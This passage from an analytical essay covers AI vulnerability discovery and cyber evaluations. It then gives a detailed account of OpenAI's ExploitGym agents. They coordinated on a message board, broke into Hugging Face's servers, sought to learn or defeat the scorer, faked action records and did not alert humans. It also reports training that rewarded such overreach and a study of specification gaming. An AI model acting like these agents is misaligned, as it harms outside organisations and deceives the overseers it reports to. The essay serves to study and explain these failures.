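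A memory-safe programming language would probably have prevented only 14 of the 81. Memory errors like these are also the easiest for an automatic detector to confirm. For most of the others, somebody has to decide whether the program's behaviour is intended, a harmless bug or a security problem.

Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that checks open-source projects without charge, ran into this problem in November. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, describes receiving 45 reports of vulnerabilities, produced by a model that Anthropic does not seem to name. The curl team confirmed five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three more weren't bugs at all. The last report had the matter backwards, and its suggested repair would have created the vulnerability it warned about. So 41 of the 45 reports found something wrong with the code, but only five were right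 about what it meant for security. (The team had also become stricter about what it accepts as a vulnerability.)

Mozilla's experience was much more favourable. It rated 180 of the 271 bugs as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. Some had been in the browser for 15 or 20 years, and several would have helped an attacker escape the sandbox, a type of flaw that fuzzers rarely find. Mozilla bases these ratings on crash symptoms, without building an exploit, and says that a single serious bug is usually not enough to compromise Firefox. It worked closely with Anthropic, but it also had to write and ship the fixes, which is a lot of work to do just for publicity.

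The search records also show that the models repeatedly tried to escape Firefox's sandbox by one route and failed. Mozilla had earlier blocked that route by changing the browser's design instead of fixing individual flaws. A world model helps a searcher find the flaws that remain in a defence, but it can't help find a kind of flaw that the designers have eliminated.

According to Mozilla, an elite human researcher could have found any of the flaws. Supporters of the deflationary reading could reasonably say that the model persistently applied known ideas. Carlini and colleagues more or less agree, describing exploit writing as mostly a mechanical matter of combining familiar techniques. They add that most human attackers don't invent new techniques either.

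### Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute

AISI does not sell models, and it compares them under the same limits. In April 2026, it gave Mythos Preview expert-level security exercises that no model could complete before April 2025. The model succeeded 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

AISI also built a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps, or about 20 hours for a human expert. Each model could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, while Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. This is independent evidence that a better model gets further with the same token limit, though tokens cost more for some models than for others.

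AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon matched that result, finishing the attack in three of ten attempts. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished it in six of ten. In three of ten attempts, it also completed a second simulated network, which no model had done before. Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June, was modestly better again. On the security company Irregular's test of complete attacks, it succeeded in 36.7% of runs, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8.

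For a different set of exercises, AISI limited every model to 2.5 million tokens per task and estimated how long a human expert would need for the tasks that models can reliably complete. By February 2026 that time had been doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the trend, though AISI could not tell by how much, because it had only six tasks that take an expert more than eight hours. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and the sixth as well once AISI removed the token limit.

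Extra computation can therefore make up for some of the difference in quality between models. AISI found that Mythos Preview was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens. *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (Willison, 2026) quotes the writer Drew Breunig, who concludes that security is becoming a contest of spending, in which defenders must spend more tokens finding exploits than attackers will spend using them. His conclusion resembles the arithmetic of the defender's head start in fuzzing, but it goes further than AISI's evidence. AISI's tests measured progress through networks with known weaknesses, not how the cost of finding the next unknown flaw rises as developers keep repairing a program.

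The simulated networks also had no active defenders, and a model faced no penalty for setting off an alarm, so a failed trial could not end the search. The attacks started from inside the network. For these reasons, AISI says it cannot tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

### More flaws than developers can repair

By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to the developers of 680 open-source projects and knew of repairs for 629 of the vulnerabilities, or about 12%. Some developers may have repaired flaws without saying so. People may also disagree about which discoveries count as useful, because Anthropic's rate of true positives includes duplicates and problems that developers have decided not to fix (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026).

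Finding vulnerabilities has become much faster, but people still do most of the work of fixing them. More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort. By late May, Stenberg's curl project was receiving more than one security report a day, twice the 2025 rate, and he wrote that his wife had expressed concern about his working hours for the first time. Many open-source projects lack curl's full-time staff and depend on volunteers.

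Language models also make published repairs more useful to attackers. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview the public identifiers of known vulnerabilities and the changes that repaired them, and the model built working exploits without further help. They say this used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks for each flaw. One exploit, which gave an ordinary user full control of a Linux computer, took less than a day and cost under $2,000. Palo Alto Networks estimates that organisations take 55 days to install a patch, so an attacker with a similar model would have most of that time to use the exploit.

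## AI agents that reached real systems during tests in 2026

The companies in AISI's tests were simulated, so nobody lost anything when a model broke into one. In July 2026, AI agents taking a hacking test at OpenAI broke into a real company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had asked them to break in, and they did it while trying to score well on the test.

Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August: a technical report by OpenAI and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two investigators from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report, but METR says it noted in the text any omission important to the conclusions.

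### A test with impossible tasks

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, the agent is told about a vulnerability in a program and has to build a working exploit from it. As proof, the agent has to bring back a "flag", a piece of data kept inside the target. The instructions said that an agent would fail if it got the flag any other way.

Many of the named vulnerabilities don't lead to the flag. METR reports that ExploitGym's creators estimate 30 to 40% of the targets are impossible. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the tasks, or 22%. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

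OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on these tasks on 7 July. It intended each agent to work alone and without internet access, and it had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the most the models could do. About 95% of the agents in the later attack ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which is sold to the public.

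### From a request for help to a break-in

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July | An agent with an impossible task leaves a request for help where other agents can read it, and others reply. This becomes their main message board. |
| 9 July | Agents confirm that they can work out the flag for any task without exploiting anything. |
| 10 July | One agent finds working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posts them on the board. |
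| 11 July | The same agent finds a way to read data from a Hugging Face server. About eleven hours later, another agent runs its own commands on one. |
| 12 July | A large share of the agents stop at the same moment. METR could not find out why. |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts out the rest. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has had a security incident. |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible and informs Hugging Face. |

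About 1,200 agents used the board and sent over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack. According to OpenAI, they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained administrator access to parts of its infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. They also copied private data and put some of it in public repositories. They gained control of several groups of machines less than 13 hours after running the first command on a server.

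Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs before the breach. Its agents had been leaving each other notes since May. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged an ExploitGym run in which agents were using a message board, but the staff on duty advised that the run could continue. A week later, the agents' traffic overloaded an internal service. OpenAI repaired the service, wiped the board and restarted the tests on 7 July, but the agents had a new board by the next evening.

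Hundreds of agents could make failed attempts against Hugging Face's servers for two days without either company cutting them off, so d, as defined in the first section, was close to zero for most of the attack. OpenAI disabled ExploitGym on 20 July and stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July.

### The scorer that did not check

Within about four hours, agents had a way to produce every flag, according to Greenblatt (2026). Many did not submit the flags then, because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check the record of their work and reject any flag obtained by a shortcut. They used the word "poisoned" for an agent that had already seen its flag. For the next few days, they looked for ways to make a shortcut look legitimate or to hide the evidence of one.

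The agents targeted Hugging Face because it might hold records of earlier test runs, which could show how the scorer worked. METR had an AI model sort the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Agents could have more than one reason, and 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 89 wanted solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 mentioned helping other agents. The main reason seemed to be learning about the scorer for around 60% of the agents and finding solutions or records for roughly 30%.

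OpenAI gives a different motive, saying the agents were trying to find or steal the solutions, as Fortune (2026) had reported in July. METR's version is more convincing because many of the agents were already sure that their tasks had no solution to steal. But the two motives are hard to tell apart, since a record of a successful run would reveal both, and METR did not have time to check the sorting in detail.

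OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. The agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

The agents predicted from a document that a certain move would fail, so they didn't try it, though it would have scored perfectly. The prediction was sensible but wrong about the system they faced. This is hard to reconcile with the deflationary reading, on which a system only tries possibilities and keeps those that score well, because a process that makes no predictions has no reason to avoid an untested move. So the agents had a world model, and they went to Hugging Face because of an error in it.

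How the agents dealt with the lack of feedback also looks like more than blind search. The system shut each agent down after its one submission, so an agent could not learn from its own result. Agents therefore asked others that had little time left, or that had already seen their flags, to risk their own chances by running experiments and to leave the results on the board. One volunteer reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another tried something that other agents thought might crash it, and it never reported back. Agents then filled the board with warnings not to repeat the test.

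Because the agents could warn each other, as bacteria cannot, one failure was enough to rule out an experiment for all of them. But they were less careful when their systems began to reset unexpectedly. Some agents announced a pattern based on very little data and made forecasts that turned out wrong.

### Written reasoning as evidence

Most of what is known about the agents' motives comes from their chains of thought, the text a model writes before it acts. This text may not reflect what drives the action. A model can produce a plausible justification for something it would have done anyway, or leave out the real reason.

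In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) put seven models in charge of a Linux computer and made them write their thoughts in a separate field with every command. The thoughts were meant to help the judges, which were also language models, tell a technical misunderstanding from a deliberate choice, but the judges also flagged excessive actions when the thoughts stated no intention. Azarm and colleagues call the validity of models' stated reasoning an open question. The estimated rate of power-seeking, such as taking more access than a task requires, was between zero and about 5% for each model. Specification gaming was a more pronounced problem.

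In the Hugging Face case, the agents' reasoning about the scorer deserves more trust than usual because it explains their behaviour. They warned newcomers not to look at the flags, or answers, for their own tasks. It is hard to see why they would do this unless they really were acting on an expectation that the scorer would be strict.

The agents' remarks about right and wrong are harder to interpret. One agent noted that "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra", meaning that Hugging Face was off limits. METR found many similar statements and no case of an agent concluding that the attack was part of the task. Such thoughts occasionally changed what the agents did. One agent recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out of it. Another wanted to email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but asked the board first. It dropped the idea after a third agent vetoed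 the email as social engineering.

The agents usually carried on. One admitted that the attack was outside the intended scope but continued, writing, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR searched all the transcripts and found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none of them tried to.

Schneier argued that AI systems are dangerous partly because they do not know that a trick is a cheat. These agents could say that it was one, but that rarely stopped them. The transcripts can't show whether they understood the norm and gave it little weight or had only learned to produce the words, and the effect on Hugging Face was the same either way. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's own account, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously, though such good intentions do little to protect the target.

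METR's evidence also has weaknesses. There was far too much text for three people to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. At least 7% of the transcripts contain faked records of actions. The fakes METR found were small, obvious tests, but better ones would have been harder to find. The agents did not appear to try to disguise their chains of thought, so these are probably a better guide here than they would be for a model that expected somebody to check them.

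### What training rewarded

The deflationary reading works better as an explanation of where the agents got their habits. OpenAI reviewed its research model's training and found that reinforcement learning had rewarded similar behaviour many times. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and was rewarded. In another, a social media post had to show a particular time, but the tools provided no way to set it. The agent took control of more of the system than it should have, changed the time and was also rewarded.

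Probing of this kind and the more serious forms of unauthorised communication between agents both became more frequent over at least one training run. This behaviour could increase without anyone at OpenAI intending it, just as the simulated robot arm flipped the block without its designers intending it.

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, tested whether such training has this effect more generally. They built eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something its users would not want. In one, a customer service agent has to send every customer a link for rating the conversation, but it can raise its score by leaving out the link when the customer is angry. In another, the model has to summarise a set of articles, one of which is an empty file, and the scoring program checks little more than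 the format of the answers. Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the empty file, read the scoring program and made up a summary.

All the models exploited at least some settings, Grok 4 most often and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often. These models are from 2025, so the ranking is of limited use now. The comparison of four pairs of open models is more informative. In each pair, one model was trained from the other with reinforcement learning on problems such as mathematics and programming, and the further-trained model gamed the tests 32% to 170% more often. The rate rose by an average of 301% in the coding settings, to about four times the original, and by 43% in the others.

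Some of this increase may be due to the trained models being more competent. The models without the extra training often got stuck in the more complicated settings, so they could not have cheated there even if they had tried. The trained models also wrote more about how the scoring worked, but Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues point out that the other models may have considered it too without writing it down.

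In most of these settings, a model gets no score to learn from before it acts. A customer service agent that leaves out the link cannot be learning by trial and error that angry customers give bad ratings. If it is gaming the score, it either predicts the bad ratings or has a habit from training that fits the situation. The model went through trial and error earlier, on other tasks, and carried over what it learned.

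Telling the models not to exploit a particular feature of the test, or allowing them to give up, substantially reduced the gaming but did not end it. OpenAI reports that in preliminary experiments, the instructions and software it uses in its products cut the tendency to attack outside systems during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. If that reduction had applied equally to all 700 attackers, about seven would have remained. That could still be enough for a break-in, because a single agent supplied both the credentials and the first way into a server.

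The wording of the instructions also matters. ExploitGym's instructions forbade shortcuts by saying what would count as a failure. The agents seem to have treated this as information about the scorer and worked on getting past the scorer.

### Many attempts, or attempts worth making?

The attack may have succeeded because OpenAI ran so many agents that some were bound to find a way in by chance, or because the agents' broad knowledge of software made each attempt fairly likely to make progress. Four observations would help distinguish these explanations.

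| Observation | If numbers did the work | If knowledge did the work | In the published reports? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed attempts before each important discovery | Very many | Few | No count |
| Separate agents making the same discovery | Rare | Common | Several cases |
| A weaker model with equally many agents | Does nearly as well | Does much worse | Not tested |
| One agent alone, with plenty of time | Almost always fails | Often succeeds | Not tested |

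The repeated discoveries suggest that the agents relied on knowledge rather than blind search. OpenAI says that two agents independently broke out of the same layer of their test environment on 9 July. METR found that agents had set up two message boards within about five hours, the second by an agent unaware of the first, and that several had separately learned to fake records of their actions. Discoveries that depend on extraordinary luck don't usually happen twice in a day. However, these agents were copies of one or two models, and their training had rewarded some of the same tricks, so their discoveries were less independent than they would have been if different people had made them.

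The small number of trials is also evidence against blind search. If each of the 1,200 agents on the board had issued 10,000 commands, they would have made 12 million trials in total, roughly a millionth of what OSS-Fuzz ran in a single day in 2017. Twelve million random commands sent to a company's servers, with no coverage signal to show partial progress, would have achieved nothing.

The number of agents still mattered a great deal. If an agent has a one in 1,000 chance of finding a way into a server, it will almost certainly fail by itself, but 700 such agents have a 50% chance that at least one succeeds. The other agents could then use that success through the board. METR thinks the agents reached some milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability could not have reached alone, though it says this is hard to know without further experiments. At most 6% of the agents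 that OpenAI launched used the main board, so a much smaller test might have passed without an incident.

A single agent can also go beyond its task. In August 2026, AISI reported that agents in its own tests took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of 122 runs. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has described similar escapes by its agents, and that METR has documented dozens of further incidents across all the major AI companies.

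Knowledge therefore seems to have been necessary in the Hugging Face attack, while using many agents turned a modest chance of success into a good one. How much each contributed is unknown. The obvious experiment would be to rerun the test in a sealed copy of the environment, with different models, different numbers of agents, and with and without the message board. METR could not do this because it had no access to the research model. OpenAI says it has deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers can't use it either.
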